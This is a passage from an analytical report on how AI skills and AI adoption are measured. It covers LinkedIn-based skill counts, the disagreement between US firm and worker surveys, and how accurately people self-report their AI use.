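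### CBRE's 751,000 AI-skilled workers

According to CBRE's *Which markets have the most Tech Talent specializing in Artificial Intelligence?* (2026), 751,000 tech workers in the US and Canada had AI skills in mid-2026, 45 percent more than a year earlier. The data come from LinkedIn Talent Insights, a service that summarises members' profiles. A note in the 2024 edition explains that CBRE counted members whose own profiles gave a tech occupation and listed skills in AI and machine learning, but it does not list the skills that qualify.

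The count was 325,000 in 2024 and 517,000 in 2025, according to The State of AI (2026), a website that analysed the figures. It rose by 234,000 in the latest year. Official statistics in CBRE's *Scoring Tech Talent 2026* (2026) show that tech employment grew by 108,760 jobs in the US and 91,300 in Canada during 2025, or about 200,000 in all. The periods differ by six months, but the AI count seems to have grown by more than total tech employment.

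The two figures could both measure hiring, contrary to what The State of AI concludes, because employers can hire AI specialists while cutting other staff. CBRE describes restructuring of this kind in the US tech industry. The comparison does show that not all the extra AI workers were additions to the workforce. CBRE (2026) also attributes the growth in San Francisco and New York partly to employers converting existing jobs into AI-skilled roles. An engineer who learns to build AI systems in her existing job gains real skills without being newly hired.

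It is also possible that nobody became more skilled. Ignoring people who list skills they lack, the count is the number of skilled people times the share of them who list the skill. Each row of this table starts from 2.59 million skilled people in 2025, 20 percent of whom list the skill, and ends at CBRE's count for 2026.

| What changed | Skilled people in 2026 | Share listing the skill in 2026 | Count in 2026 |
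|---|---|---|---|
| Only the listing | 2.59 million | 29% | 751,000 |
| Only the skills | 3.76 million | 20% | 751,000 |
| Both | 3.10 million | 24.2% | 751,000 |

The 20 percent is invented, but any starting share gives the same result as long as it rises by 45 percent. We can't tell these cases apart from CBRE's figure. Given the reward for listing AI skills and the attention AI has received, the share listing them has very probably risen. The 45 percent is therefore more likely to overstate the growth in skills than to understate it.

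Official figures for a related occupation point to slower growth. The number of data scientists employed in the US rose by 12.4 percent, or 29,000 jobs, in 2025. Many AI workers have other titles, so this is only a partial check.

CBRE's comparison of cities is more convincing than its growth rate. CBRE finds that 26 percent of tech workers in the San Francisco Bay Area have AI skills, compared with 17 percent in New York. The Bay Area also leads in job adverts, with AI-related roles making up 57 percent of advertised tech jobs there in June 2026 and 31 percent nationally. Employers write these adverts, so they are not affected by workers embellishing their profiles, although employers can add fashionable words too.

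The exact percentages are less reliable. The State of AI reports 98,699 AI-skilled workers in the Bay Area. Dividing that by the official count of 375,730 tech workers gives CBRE's 26 percent, so the share seems to combine a LinkedIn count with a government headcount. A city where more tech workers use LinkedIn would get a higher share even if its workers were no more skilled.

News coverage can confuse data on tech employment with data on AI skills. Fortune (2026) reported that New York had become the largest tech workforce in North America and connected this to Wall Street's demand for AI talent. But the ranking is based on government headcounts, which would be the same whether or not the tech workers banks hired had AI skills.

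### What profiles get right

There is a good case for using listed skills to compare large groups. Dorn and colleagues treat one person's list as a very noisy measure, but they average over millions of people and find patterns that match what economists know about careers. Graduates aged 23 to 24 list an average of 14.6 skills. The average rises to 22.2 by age 49 to 50 and then levels off, much as earnings do. It also rises faster with the years people have worked than with the years since they graduated. This suggests that people add skills as they learn them at work, not just as they get older.

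The skills people list also vary with their education. Graduates with two-year associate's degrees list 18.3 skills, those with bachelor's degrees 19.6 and those with master's degrees 21.2. People with doctorates or professional degrees list fewer skills than those with master's degrees, but the share that is specific to a few occupations is about twice as large. Such skills make up at least 30 percent of those listed by health, science and law graduates and less than 10 percent of those listed by arts and social science graduates. These differences would be hard to explain if people filled in their profiles carelessly.

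Men and women list almost the same number of skills in their mid-twenties, but by their mid-forties men list about three more. Dorn and colleagues suggest that women gain skills more slowly after having children. Another possible explanation is that men are more willing to advertise their skills. To test this, the researchers compared men and women in the same occupations and found no gap up to age 28, which counts against the idea that men promote themselves more at every age. Men might still start to promote themselves more as they compete for senior jobs, and both explanations may be partly right.

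Some profile data also agree with official records. *Monitoring Gender Gaps via LinkedIn Advertising Estimates* (2023) used the audience sizes that LinkedIn quotes to advertisers in Italy. It found that gender gaps on LinkedIn correlated strongly with those in official employment data, even though people aged 25 to 34 were overrepresented on LinkedIn. *World Bank Group-LinkedIn Data Insights* (Zhu and Fritzler, 2018) describes the methods and validation for a much larger project, which covers skills, industry employment and migration in over 100 countries. Researchers can check the employment and migration data directly against official statistics, but they can't check the skills data the same way because official statistics don't count people who can do machine learning.

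Data companies try to correct for people who don't have profiles. Revelio Labs estimates how likely someone in a given occupation and country is to have a profile, and gives more weight to people who are less likely to have one. If 80 percent of US software developers and 20 percent of US nurses had profiles, each developer's profile would count as 1.25 developers and each nurse's as five nurses.

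For other countries, Revelio multiplies a likelihood for the occupation by a likelihood for the country, which assumes the two are independent. In a country with half the US coverage, it would estimate that 40 percent of developers and 10 percent of nurses have profiles. If developers there were as likely to have profiles as American developers, and hardly any nurses had one, the weighted data would contain too many developers and too few nurses.

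Revelio also uses a statistical model to estimate recent job changes that people have not yet added to their profiles. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026), one of several studies that use profiles to track jobs, used both corrections. It still included only firms headquartered in the Americas or Europe, because coverage elsewhere is thinner and has grown over time.

Revelio Labs' *Revelio Public Labor Statistics* draws on more than 100 million US profiles, which the company says cover two thirds of employed people. The Richmond Fed's *Public and Private Labor Market Data* lists these statistics among the substitutes analysts used when a government shutdown halted official US jobs figures in autumn 2025. This use is reasonable because analysts can compare Revelio's job counts with the official series once publication resumes.

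Lightcast warns in *Self-Reported Nature of Profile Data* that its profiles may not match official statistics and may contain too many people who call themselves "CEO" or "Owner". Rathinam and Kinoshita used Lightcast data without relying on the AI skills people list. They multiplied the share of job adverts in each occupation that involved developing AI by the number of people in that occupation. With 52 percent of data scientist adverts involving AI development, 1,000 data scientists would count as 520 AI developers. The method assumes that current staff do the same mix of work that employers advertise for, an assumption nobody has tested directly for AI roles.

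Weighting the data can correct for who has a LinkedIn profile, but it can't show whether a nurse who lists prompt engineering is good at it, or how many nurses have the skill but don't list it.

### Why predicting pay does not validate a skill

Listed skills predict pay about as well as education and experience do. Dorn and colleagues sorted the skills into 48 groups, which explained 24.4 percent of the variation in pay, while a detailed set of 45 measures of education and experience explained 23.8 percent. Together, they explained 31.9 percent. Each additional listed skill was associated with about 0.6 percent higher pay. Differences in listed skills could also account for 46 percent of the pay gap between men and women, compared with 36 percent for education and experience.

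However, LinkedIn profiles do not include salaries, so the pay figures are Revelio's estimates, based mainly on each person's job title, employer and location, with some allowance for experience. The results therefore show that people who list certain skills tend to hold jobs that usually pay well. Dorn and colleagues got similar results when they gave each person the earnings of a comparable worker in a Census Bureau survey, but these were not the person's own earnings either.

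Listing a skill can predict this kind of pay even if nobody who lists the skill has it. Suppose 100 software engineers earn $130,000 each and 100 office assistants earn $45,000 each. If 40 of the engineers and five of the assistants list machine learning, those who list it earn about $121,000 on average and everyone else about $78,000. The $43,000 difference exists because the higher-paid engineers are more likely to list the skill, and it would be just as large if none of the 45 had it.

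Actual salaries would be better evidence, though not conclusive. Recruiters in the experiment by Stephany and colleagues favoured candidates who declared AI skills without proving them. If a false claim helps someone get a better job, it will predict higher pay for the same reason a true one does. The graduates' profiles also date from 2019, before ChatGPT, and none of the 48 skill groups is named after AI. The results for skills like "accounting" may therefore tell us little about skills like "prompt engineering".

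### Has anyone tested people who list AI skills?

No published study appears to have tested the skills of people who list AI skills on LinkedIn. The closest evidence concerns programming skills on job applicants' CVs. In *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (2025), Aka, Palikot and colleagues studied applicants for a junior web development job that required React, JavaScript and CSS, three standard tools for building websites. An AI system interviewed the applicants for 30 to 40 minutes, set them a short coding task and graded each skill. About 21 percent had listed at least one of the three skills but received the lowest grade for it, "Not Familiar", and 7.5 percent had done so for all three. An audit of 720 other candidates for a range of jobs found that 21.6 percent had at least one such mismatch.

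An independent developer checked 60 of the interviews and agreed with 96 percent of the AI system's decisions on whether an applicant had shown any skill. The developer was stricter in the seven cases where they disagreed. The grades therefore look sound, although two members of the research team are affiliated with the company that runs the interviews. The sample is a bigger concern, because only a quarter of the applicants invited to an interview completed it. Inflated claims were more common among younger and less experienced candidates, so employers will probably see more of these claims when hiring for junior jobs than for senior ones.

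The true rate for AI skills could be higher or lower than 21 percent. An interviewer can quickly find out whether someone knows any JavaScript, but "artificial intelligence" on a profile may mean training neural networks or asking ChatGPT to write emails. The grading was also lenient, since someone who knew a little JavaScript would pass.

A proper study would test a random sample of people who list AI skills alongside similar people who do not, because testing the second group would show how many skilled people the count misses. CBRE's count of 751,000 is 9.9 percent of the 7.6 million tech workers in the US and Canada. Suppose 3 percent of workers without AI skills list one anyway. If 60 percent of workers with AI skills list one, the correction formula from the first section gives about 0.9 million skilled workers. If only 29 percent do, it gives 2 million.

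LinkedIn has started to add evidence of skills from other companies. Fortune (2026) reported in January that makers of AI tools, including the coding platforms Replit and Lovable, would issue certificates for members to display, based on how they use the tools rather than on a test. Social Media Today describes a later expansion to more apps and other technical skills. The certificates are harder to fake than skills members list themselves, but each company judges users of its own product and benefits from certifying many of them. Researchers would also need to check that the certificates reward good work and not just frequent use.

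## Why do surveys of AI adoption disagree?

Allen compares three surveys that put US AI adoption at 18, 41 and 78 percent at the end of 2025. The figures differ partly because one counts firms, one counts workers, and one counts everyone who works at a firm that has adopted AI. But question wording and the choice of respondents seem to matter more.

The 18 percent comes from the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS), which the Census Bureau runs every two weeks. It covers 1.2 million businesses, split into six groups that take turns, so each firm gets the questions every 12 weeks. About 20,000 firms respond in each round. The 41 percent comes from the Real-Time Population Survey (RPS), which asks 5,000 to 6,000 people about generative AI each quarter. The 78 percent comes from the Survey of Business Uncertainty (SBU), a survey of business executives run by the Atlanta Fed, another regional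 branch of the US central bank. In November 2025, 1,032 executives answered its questions about AI.

| Survey | What the figure measures | Late 2025 | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| BTOS | Firms that used AI in the past two weeks | 18% | 25.0% (two weeks to 1 November 2026) |
| RPS | Workers who use generative AI for their job | 41% | 43% (early 2026) |
| SBU | Workers whose firm uses AI | 78% | No second reading by April 2026 |

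The latest BTOS figure is from *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a running table of the results kept by the consultancy Kent Applied. *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026), a study of European workers, cites the 43 percent figure from the RPS economists.

### How much of the gap is arithmetic?

In a hypothetical group of 100 firms, 95 have four workers each, and 15 percent of these small firms use AI. The other five have 200 workers each, and 60 percent of these large firms use AI. About 14 small firms and three large ones therefore use AI, an adoption rate of 17 percent. But the five large firms employ 1,000 of the 1,380 workers, so 48 percent of workers are at a firm that uses AI. If half the workers at adopting firms use it themselves, and nobody else does, 24 percent of workers are users. All three figures correctly describe the same 100 firms.

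Employment weighting accounts for only 14 of the 60 points between BTOS and the SBU. Bonney and colleagues analysed extra AI questions that BTOS carried from November 2025 and found that 18 percent of firms used AI, or 32 percent when weighted by employment. Allen considers differences in samples and units the biggest reason for the spread, but 46 points remain even when both surveys measure the share of workers at firms that use AI.

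The SBU also samples far more large firms, which use AI more. Firms with 250 or more workers supply 27 percent of its responses, against 2 percent in BTOS. The software developer Simon Willison charted BTOS adoption rates by firm size in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026). In October 2026, they ranged from about 23 percent of firms with fewer than 50 workers to 41 percent of firms with 250 or more. If the firms in the SBU's sample had used AI at those rates, about 30 percent of them would have been adopters. The SBU found 69 percent before weighting, almost a year earlier, so firm size alone doesn't explain its higher rate.

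### What counts as using AI?

The SBU gave executives a list of seven technologies, including robotics, autonomous vehicles, image processing and text generation, so a firm that used robotics but no chatbot could count as an adopter. The weighted adoption rate was 78 percent for any technology on the list, but 54 percent for large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. A list also reminds people of uses they might otherwise forget, whereas BTOS has one general question with a few examples in brackets.

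Respondents also have to decide how much use is enough to report. The Census Bureau originally designed its question to capture significant use, and Allen suspects that some firms still read it that way. A plumbing business owner who asked ChatGPT to polish two emails last week could reasonably answer no to BTOS and yes to a survey that mentions text generation.

Much of the AI use that executives report is light. In the SBU, 35 percent said they used AI for up to an hour a week, and 29 percent for one to five hours. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. It found that 69 percent of firms used AI, but the executives' own use averaged 1.5 hours a week.

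The length of the reference period has a fairly small effect on measured adoption. In the November 2025 RPS, 41 percent of workers used generative AI for their job, 35 percent had used it in the past week and 12 percent had used it daily. The two-week limit in BTOS would therefore lower the adoption rate in a worker survey by only a few points. It should lower the rate in a survey of large firms even less, because someone in a large firm has probably used AI in any two-week period.

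Growth estimates can be distorted when they compare survey questions that cover different periods of use. Henseke reports that US worker use rose from 26 percent in late 2024 to 43 percent by early 2026. The 26 percent matches the RPS figure for *weekly* use of generative AI in November 2024, when 31 percent of workers reported any use. If the 43 percent refers to any use, the rise was from 31 percent, or 12 points instead of 17.

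Even a consistent series varies by chance. The Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026) gives an RPS rate of 33 percent for August 2024, so use apparently fell by about two points that autumn before rising to 41 percent a year later. I doubt that many workers gave up AI in those three months, and with 5,000 responses, chance can produce a change of about that size.

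### What happened when the Census Bureau changed its question

Until November 2025, BTOS asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services". The U.S. Census Bureau's *Only 3.8% of Businesses Use AI to Produce Goods and Services* (2023) reports a rate of 3.9 percent for late October and early November 2023. The rate had risen to about 10 percent by the time the Bureau changed the phrase to "in any of its business functions", keeping the same examples of AI. The next reading was 17 percent.

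This is close to a natural experiment, in which an outside event changes only one thing. Under the old wording, the rate had risen by 3.9 points in a year. Two months of growth at that pace would add less than a point, so nearly all of the seven-point jump must come from the new wording. Ramp, a financial software company whose customers' payments suggested a rate of 46.6 percent, reported the change under the headline *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* (2026). The headline is a little unfair, because the old question was about something narrower and the mistake was to quote the answer as the share of firms that used AI.

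The jump varied a lot by industry. Allen gives increases of 10.6 points (47 percent) for professional services and 7.5 points (159 percent) for manufacturing. These figures imply that the rate went from about 23 to 33 percent in professional services and from about 5 to 12 percent in manufacturing. Professional services had the higher rate both times, but the ratio between the two fell from almost five to less than three. These ratios are rough, because the think tank EIG puts the standard errors of BTOS industry rates at about 1 to 3 points.

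A plausible reason for the difference is that the old question covered only AI used to produce goods or services. That already included much of a law firm's use, such as drafting contracts, but missed uses like a furniture maker writing an advert.

The new wording also changed how firms ranked by size. Under the old question, firms with one to four workers had some of the highest adoption rates, along with the very largest firms. Under the new one, the smallest firms had about the same rate as other firms with fewer than 20 workers. Large firms have marketing, finance and personnel departments, and the new question counted AI use there. Among firms with 250 or more workers, Willison's averages rose from around 12 percent in September 2025 to around 30 percent in February 2026.

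The better question caused a break in the series. Under the old wording, adoption grew by 3.9 points, or 68 percent, in the year to September 2025. Under the new wording, it grew from 17.3 percent in mid-November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026, a rise of 7.3 points, or 42 percent. Growth was therefore faster in points but slower in percentage terms. A broader question counts more firms from the start, which tends to make the rise in points larger and the percentage growth smaller. The Bureau could have avoided the problem by asking half the sample the old question for a few months, so that analysts could link the two series.

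The break also left open whether AI use among large companies really dipped in summer 2025. That September, the investment firm Apollo published a chart of BTOS data in which their use seemed to fall from about 14 to 12 percent. Under the new wording, it rose from about 30 to 41 percent between early 2026 and October, so a lasting decline is very unlikely. But the newer figures can't confirm or rule out the earlier dip, because the survey didn't ask the broader question that summer.

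A year later the Bureau changed the wording again, this time because of a White House executive order (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026). Since 19 October 2026, BTOS has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly called AI. The share of firms answering yes barely moved, from 24.6 percent before the change to 24.2 and then 25.0 percent after it.

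The Bureau changed the examples as well as the name, so we can't conclude that the name makes no difference. The examples now include marketing, coding and customer service, which may have led some firms to say yes while the unfamiliar name led others not to. At the end of 2025, 10 to 11 percent of firms were unsure whether they used AI. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) puts the share at 13.9 percent after the change, but adds that no link to the new name has been established.

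### Is the US ahead of Europe?

Surveys of workers show much higher AI use in the US than in Europe, but surveys of firms show lower use. In the European Working Conditions Survey, which covered about 36,600 workers in 35 countries, 12 percent said in 2024 that they used AI tools such as ChatGPT at work, compared with more than 30 percent of US workers in the RPS. But 13.5 percent of European Union firms with ten or more workers used AI that year, according to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, while BTOS found 5 to 7 percent in the US.

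The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) attributes the low US figure mostly to survey wording. Researchers had taken the figure as a sign that AI was spreading slowly among firms, or that workers were using it without their employers' knowledge. Eurostat shows firms a list of AI technologies and asks whether they use any of them for any purpose. Among EU firms that use AI, only 21 percent use it in production, while 35 percent use it for marketing and sales, 31 percent for organising business processes and 23 percent for accounting.

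If we count only firms that used AI to produce goods or services, the US was ahead of the EU. In early 2025, about 7 percent of US firms did so, compared with an EU average of about 4 percent, and only Austria and Sweden had higher rates than the US. So wording explains why the firm surveys seemed to contradict the worker surveys.

Question wording explains the size of the gap less well. In Europe, the share of firms using AI for any purpose is on average five times the share using it in production. The St. Louis Fed economists used this relationship to predict that 34 percent of US firms used AI for any purpose. When the Census Bureau broadened its question a few months later, it found a rate of 17 percent. A prediction based on the October 2025 production figure of 10 percent would have been 45 percent, even further off.

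Leaving out the smallest US firms, as Eurostat does, makes little difference. The economists suspect that BTOS misses some use because it asks one general question instead of going through a list. They point out that BTOS's longer sets of AI questions produce higher rates. But the 2026 set covered 15 business functions, and even its figure for firms whose workers use AI in their tasks was only 23 percent.

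I think the surveys disagree partly because American respondents read "producing goods or services" more broadly than Europeans read "production." Europeans see "production" listed next to marketing and accounting, while Americans see their phrase alone and have nowhere else to count a consultant's AI-written report. The small jump in professional services is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

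The broader wording reduced the contradiction, but the adoption rate among US firms, 17 percent in November 2025, was still slightly below the EU's 20 percent for that year. The US lead among workers looks more secure, and the St. Louis Fed economists attribute much of it to differences in the workforce and in how firms are managed.

Within Europe, worker and firm surveys agree rather well about which countries are ahead. Henseke compared the two and found a correlation of 0.87 across 31 countries and 0.86 across 303 combinations of country and industry. This is good evidence for the ranking, especially since workers answered in face-to-face interviews and firms' IT managers answered online.

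Slovenia is the main exception. Its firms report about as much AI use as firms in Germany and Austria, but its workers report roughly half as much as workers there. Workers in Italy, Portugal, Serbia, and Bosnia and Herzegovina also report less use than their firms' answers would suggest. One explanation is that some firms run AI in the background, for example to sort orders or detect fraud, where most staff never see it. In some industries, workers report more use than their firms' answers would suggest, probably because they use chatbots that their firms don't know about or don't count.

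The levels also match, with 13.8 percent of employees of comparable EU organisations using AI and 13.5 percent of firms. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the first figure is a share of people and the second a share of firms. In the example of the 100 firms, those two shares were 24 and 17 percent even though every answer was true. Equal figures can result from errors or differences that happen to cancel out.

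### Who answers for the firm?

One person answers BTOS for the whole business. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* explains that firms are first contacted by letter and email, then only by email. The respondent may not know whether the sales team uses ChatGPT, and should then answer "do not know", as 10 to 11 percent of respondents did at the end of 2025. Even if all those firms had been using AI, the adoption rate would have been about 29 percent, still far below the SBU's.

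Yotzov and colleagues argue that senior executives can best describe a firm's AI use. Executives probably do know more, but they also have more reason to present the firm as modern.

The BTOS and RPS results are hard to reconcile. Bonney and colleagues found that workers used AI for their tasks in 23 percent of firms, or 41 percent when weighted by employment. So 41 percent of workers were at a firm where, as far as the respondent knew, anyone used AI this way. But the RPS found that 41 percent of workers used generative AI themselves. Both can be right only if every worker at those firms uses it. The RPS figure for weekly use is 35 percent, which would still require about six in seven workers at those firms to use it every week.

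BTOS leaves out farms and businesses without employees, so the two surveys don't cover exactly the same workers, but that can hardly explain a gap this large. Either the people who answer for firms miss a lot of AI use, or many workers say they use AI when they don't.

Answers from large firms suggest that surveys disagree at least partly because a firm can report no AI use even when some of its workers use AI. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), 37 percent of firms with 250 or more workers reported using AI in spring 2026. The rest said no or didn't know. If only one worker in 50 used AI, each independently of the others, the chance that a firm of 250 had no users would be 0.98^250, or about 0.6 percent. So a "no" from a firm that size usually can't mean that nobody there uses AI. It more likely means that the company hasn't officially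 adopted AI, or that the respondent doesn't know workers are using it.

Allen doubts that unapproved use still explains much of the spread in survey estimates, because executives in the SBU report high adoption. That is a fair point about executives, but we can infer little from it about the people who open the Census Bureau's emails.

Non-response makes the estimates less certain. Only around 10 percent of the businesses that received Bonney and colleagues' questions responded, though that was still about 117,000 businesses. If firms that use AI were half as likely to respond as other firms, a measured rate of 18 percent would correspond to a true rate of 31 percent. If they were twice as likely, the true rate would be 10 percent. There is no particular evidence for either scenario.

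### What a single rate hides

A firm counts as an adopter in BTOS whether it uses AI in one business function or all 15. Bonney and colleagues found that 57 percent of adopters used it in three or fewer. Sales and marketing was the most common (52 percent of adopters), followed by strategy and business development (45 percent) and IT (41 percent). Use was least common in production, sourcing and distribution.

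Workers' use was similarly narrow. In 65 percent of the firms where workers used AI, they used it for three or fewer kinds of task. Writing or editing was the most common task, at 85 percent, compared with 50 percent for searching for information and 47 percent for analysing documents.

An adoption rate can therefore stay flat while existing users go from drafting adverts with AI to running their whole accounts department with it. In BTOS, AI use showed no significant change between December 2025 and May 2026 in the information industry (about 40 percent) or the finance industry (about 34 percent). This means few additional firms in those industries started using AI, but the rates don't measure how much more the existing users did with it.

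Firm adoption and worker use also overlap only partly. Workers used AI for their tasks in 23 percent of firms, but only 18 percent of firms used it in a business function. So in at least 5 percent of firms, workers used AI even though the firm did not count as an adopter. The true share must be higher, because some adopting firms had no workers using AI for their tasks.

### Which survey answers which question?

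Allen recommends BTOS for the share of US businesses that have adopted AI, the RPS for the share of workers who use generative AI, and the SBU as an upper bound on how many workers have access to AI tools at work. I mostly agree, but I have some reservations about BTOS. Its figure is best read as the share of firms that knowingly use AI as a business, and it probably understates use within large firms by a wide margin. BTOS is more reliable for comparing industries and for tracking change between November 2025 and October 2026, when the wording stayed the same.

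The SBU figure shouldn't be treated as a count of AI users. It also isn't a strict upper bound on access, because people can use a free chatbot at a firm that hasn't adopted AI.

The RPS is usually the most useful of the three for questions about jobs and productivity, because it counts the people whose work might change and asks how often they use AI. But it relies entirely on workers to remember and admit their use.

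## Do people report their own AI use accurately?

People are fairly accurate about whether they used AI if the use was recent and the rules allowed it. They are less accurate about how often they use it, and least accurate about what they use it for. The evidence comes from a few studies that compare people's answers with account records, browsing histories or chat logs. Most are small, and none covers the staff of an ordinary company.

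Studies that compare people's answers with their account records can show that people under-report AI use, but they can rarely show that people over-report it. If someone says she has never used ChatGPT but her account contains 50 messages, she is wrong. If she says she has used AI but her ChatGPT account is empty, she may have used another chatbot.

### Did they use AI at all?

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 students at Middlebury College up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture, and write an essay about it. Each session took place in two computer rooms. Students in one room, chosen at random, could use AI and had a ChatGPT account open on their screens, while students in the other were not allowed to use AI. About a week later, the students said which AI tools they had used.

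Permission to use AI raised the share of students who used it by 65.9 percentage points according to the account records, and by 60.9 points according to the students' own answers. As the first section explained, measured changes shrink by a factor of Se + Sp − 1, which here is 60.9/65.9, or 0.92. Hardly anyone in the room where AI wasn't allowed reported using it, so specificity (Sp) was close to 1, which means that about 92 percent of users reported their use. The true figure may be slightly lower, because some students who reported using AI may have used a tool that the account records didn't cover.

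That is close to a best case, since the students had permission and were remembering one session from the week before. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) studied a harder case in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They asked people on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, whether they had ever used AI to help complete a study. Of the 504 people asked directly, 11.3 percent said yes. The researchers also matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 other Prolific workers to the times when those workers were doing studies. By that measure, 68.4 percent had used ChatGPT for help at least once.

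Everyone who donated a history used ChatGPT at least weekly, compared with about 63 percent of the survey group. But if those weekly users behaved like the donors, and nobody else in the survey group had ever used AI on a study, 43 percent of the group should have said yes. That is almost four times the share who did.

Some of the remaining gap may be due to errors in the 68.4 percent figure. An AI model was used to classify which chats had helped with a study, and its labels differed from a human checker's on 12 of 100 submissions. Donors averaged about 1,750 submissions each, so a single false positive could cause a non-user to be counted as a user. Forgetting probably matters more. AI help appeared in only 1 percent of the donors' submissions, and only 13.5 percent of donors had it in at least 2 percent of theirs. Someone who asked ChatGPT about one survey question two years ago may not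 remember it, or may think it doesn't count.

So a yes-or-no question about AI use works much better when it asks about the last week than when it asks whether someone has ever used AI. It also works better when the use is a distinct event than when it takes a few seconds in the middle of another task.

### How often do they use it?

Dolan (2025), in *Most people rarely use AI*, describes a study by Emily McKinley and colleagues that collected up to 90 days of browsing history from 499 students and 455 members of the public. On average, AI websites made up 1 percent of the students' visits and 0.44 percent of the public's. Members of the public also estimated how often they used AI, and their estimates correlated only moderately with their browsing history.

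Psychologists usually call a correlation of about 0.3 to 0.5 moderate. By the formula in the section on AI skill, someone in the top half by self-reported use would have a 60 to 67 percent chance of being in the top half by recorded use. The equivalent chance for self-rated skill and test scores was about 52 percent, so people seem to judge their amount of AI use more accurately than their skill.

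Some of the mismatch comes from gaps in the records. McKinley and colleagues could only include Chrome users, and the browsing histories left out phone apps. A student who uses the ChatGPT phone app every day could truthfully report daily use and still have no AI visits on record. Visit counts also don't measure time spent. An hour in one ChatGPT tab may produce fewer visits than five minutes of clicking through search results, so 1 percent of visits could be much more than 1 percent of the time people spent online.

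Other records of AI use also have gaps. Of the 408 people who donated ChatGPT histories to Sehgal and colleagues, 76.5 percent used another AI service more than once a month, and those histories don't include that use. The browsing data that Pew Research Center (2025) bought for a study of 900 US adults leave out pages that require a login and all apps except browsers, and they may also miss work devices. Neither source would show a worker using the assistant in her word processor to shorten a report.

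Built-in AI is a problem for surveys too because people may not recognise it. In March 2025, around six in ten of those 900 adults visited a search page with an AI-generated summary, according to Pew Research Center's *What Web Browsing Data Tells Us About How AI Appears Online* (2025). Someone who read one of these summaries but used no other AI that month might well say she doesn't use AI. Whether her answer is wrong depends on how the survey defines "use".

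The moderate correlation is normal for digital media. *Why nobody can tell you how they use AI*, a blog post from Indeemo, a company that sells research software, summarises a 2021 meta-analysis by Parry and colleagues of 106 comparisons between logged and self-reported media use. The correlation was again only moderate, and self-reports rarely matched the logs. The post also describes an earlier study by Scharkow in which under-reporting and over-reporting had different predictors, which suggests that the errors are partly systematic.

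*Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) cites research showing that Facebook users overestimate how long they spend on the site but underestimate how often they visit, probably because long sessions are easier to remember than quick checks. If AI use is similar, surveys could overstate the hours people spend using AI and understate how often they use it.

*Reported vs. Logged ChatGPT Use*, a master's thesis from Delft University of Technology (Voncken, 2025), is more encouraging about averages. It compared survey answers from 24 people with 24 donated ChatGPT histories, using the same categories for both. Sessions per day and minutes per session were similar, but the survey group reported about 2.5 more sessions a week than the histories showed. Voncken did not link anyone's answers to their history, so the comparison can test whether typical reported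 use is accurate, but not whether the people who report the most use are the heaviest users. With 24 in each group, the evidence on typical use is also weak.

Survey answers are therefore good enough to separate most daily users from people who rarely use AI. They are much less reliable for estimating total use, because a few people account for so much of it. In the data from Sehgal and colleagues, 5 percent of workers made 64 percent of the AI-assisted submissions. A survey's estimate of total use depends heavily on whether these heavy users respond and how accurately they answer.

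### What do they use it for?

Contractor and Reyes also compared what students said they used AI for with what their ChatGPT conversations contained. The percentages are shares of all students who had permission to use AI.

| Purpose | In the logs | In students' answers | Answers as a share of logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining concepts | 56% | 46% | 82% |
| Drafting text | 29% | 17% | 59% |
| Editing text | 23% | 14% | 61% |

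The students who used AI but reported no use were only about 8 percent of users, too few to explain these gaps. Many others must have reported using AI but left out some of what they did with it. The gap was largest for drafting and editing, perhaps because students feel worse about having AI write for them than about having it explain things. But a student who spent 20 minutes getting explanations and ten seconds fixing a sentence may have forgotten the sentence. An AI model sorted the conversations, and it may have counted requests that students would not think of as editing. The order of the three purposes was the same in both sources.

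People report their AI use less accurately when the categories concern how they rely on AI. In *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026), 52 people who regularly asked chatbots about personal matters ranked the roles that AI played for them. An AI model then sorted about 140,000 of their past messages into eight roles. Four of these involved asking for a judgement, a decision or a finished message, and the other four involved asking for help to work something out. Only 12 of the 52 people correctly named their most frequent role, compared with the six or seven expected from random guessing.

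Their errors tended to be flattering. Asking AI to make a decision was the most common role in the messages but ranked third in people's answers. Using AI to think through what is right or wrong ranked second in their answers but second to last in the messages. When a role was among a person's top three in the messages, that person ranked it near the bottom or left it out 49 percent of the time if it was one of the more dependent roles, compared with 19 percent if it was one of the more independent ones.

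Participants may have understood the roles differently from how the model applied them when sorting their messages. Cheng and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain everything, because 92 percent of participants agreed afterwards that the report on their messages was accurate. This is fairly weak evidence, because people often accept a plausible description of themselves, especially one illustrated with their own messages. But many were surprised by the report, including one who knew they used AI a lot, "but not 66% of the time!"

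The Delft histories suggest that surveys also miss some kinds of use. The histories' owners had used ChatGPT for a median of four broad kinds of task, while survey respondents reported two. Coding and translation were especially likely to be missing from the survey answers. Survey respondents were also 54 percentage points more likely to describe a typical prompt as a short paragraph, whereas the histories contained many more one-line prompts. Surveys about the purposes of AI use probably make it look narrower and more deliberate than it is. This may also be true of the firm surveys in the previous section, in which most adopters named three or fewer business functions.

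### Do people hide their AI use?

In *Underreporting of AI use* (2026), Ling, Kale and Imas asked 338 university students about their own and their peers' AI use. About 60 percent said they used AI themselves, while their answers about peers implied that about 90 percent did. Imas said in an interview for Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (2025) that when students were asked how often they used AI, the most common answer was zero to one day a week, while the median answer for peers was four to five days.

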